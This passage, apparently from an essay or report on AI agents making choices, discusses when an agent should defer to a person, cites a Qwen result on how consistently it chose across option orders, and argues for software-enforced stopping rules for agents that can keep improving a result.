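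Asking a person makes most sense when the options are hard to compare and differ in ways that the score ignores, as with the backups. But it can take a lot of the person's time. In *When the Judge Acts*, when Qwen gave only its choice, it chose the same option in every order for just 46% of prompts. Those choices beat random selection by much more than its choices overall did (0.123 against 0.047), so agreement across orders is a useful sign that the model has a real basis for choosing. But a system that passed every disagreement to a person would have asked about more than half the prompts. The order of the options also affects people's choices, so it should vary when they are asked.

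None of these remedies helps an agent that can always improve its result a little more. It needs a stopping rule. If the user can say what an hour is worth, the rule can be a cost per hour. Otherwise, it can be a fixed time limit. The limit will be arbitrary, but if software enforces it, everyone knows the latest time the work will end.
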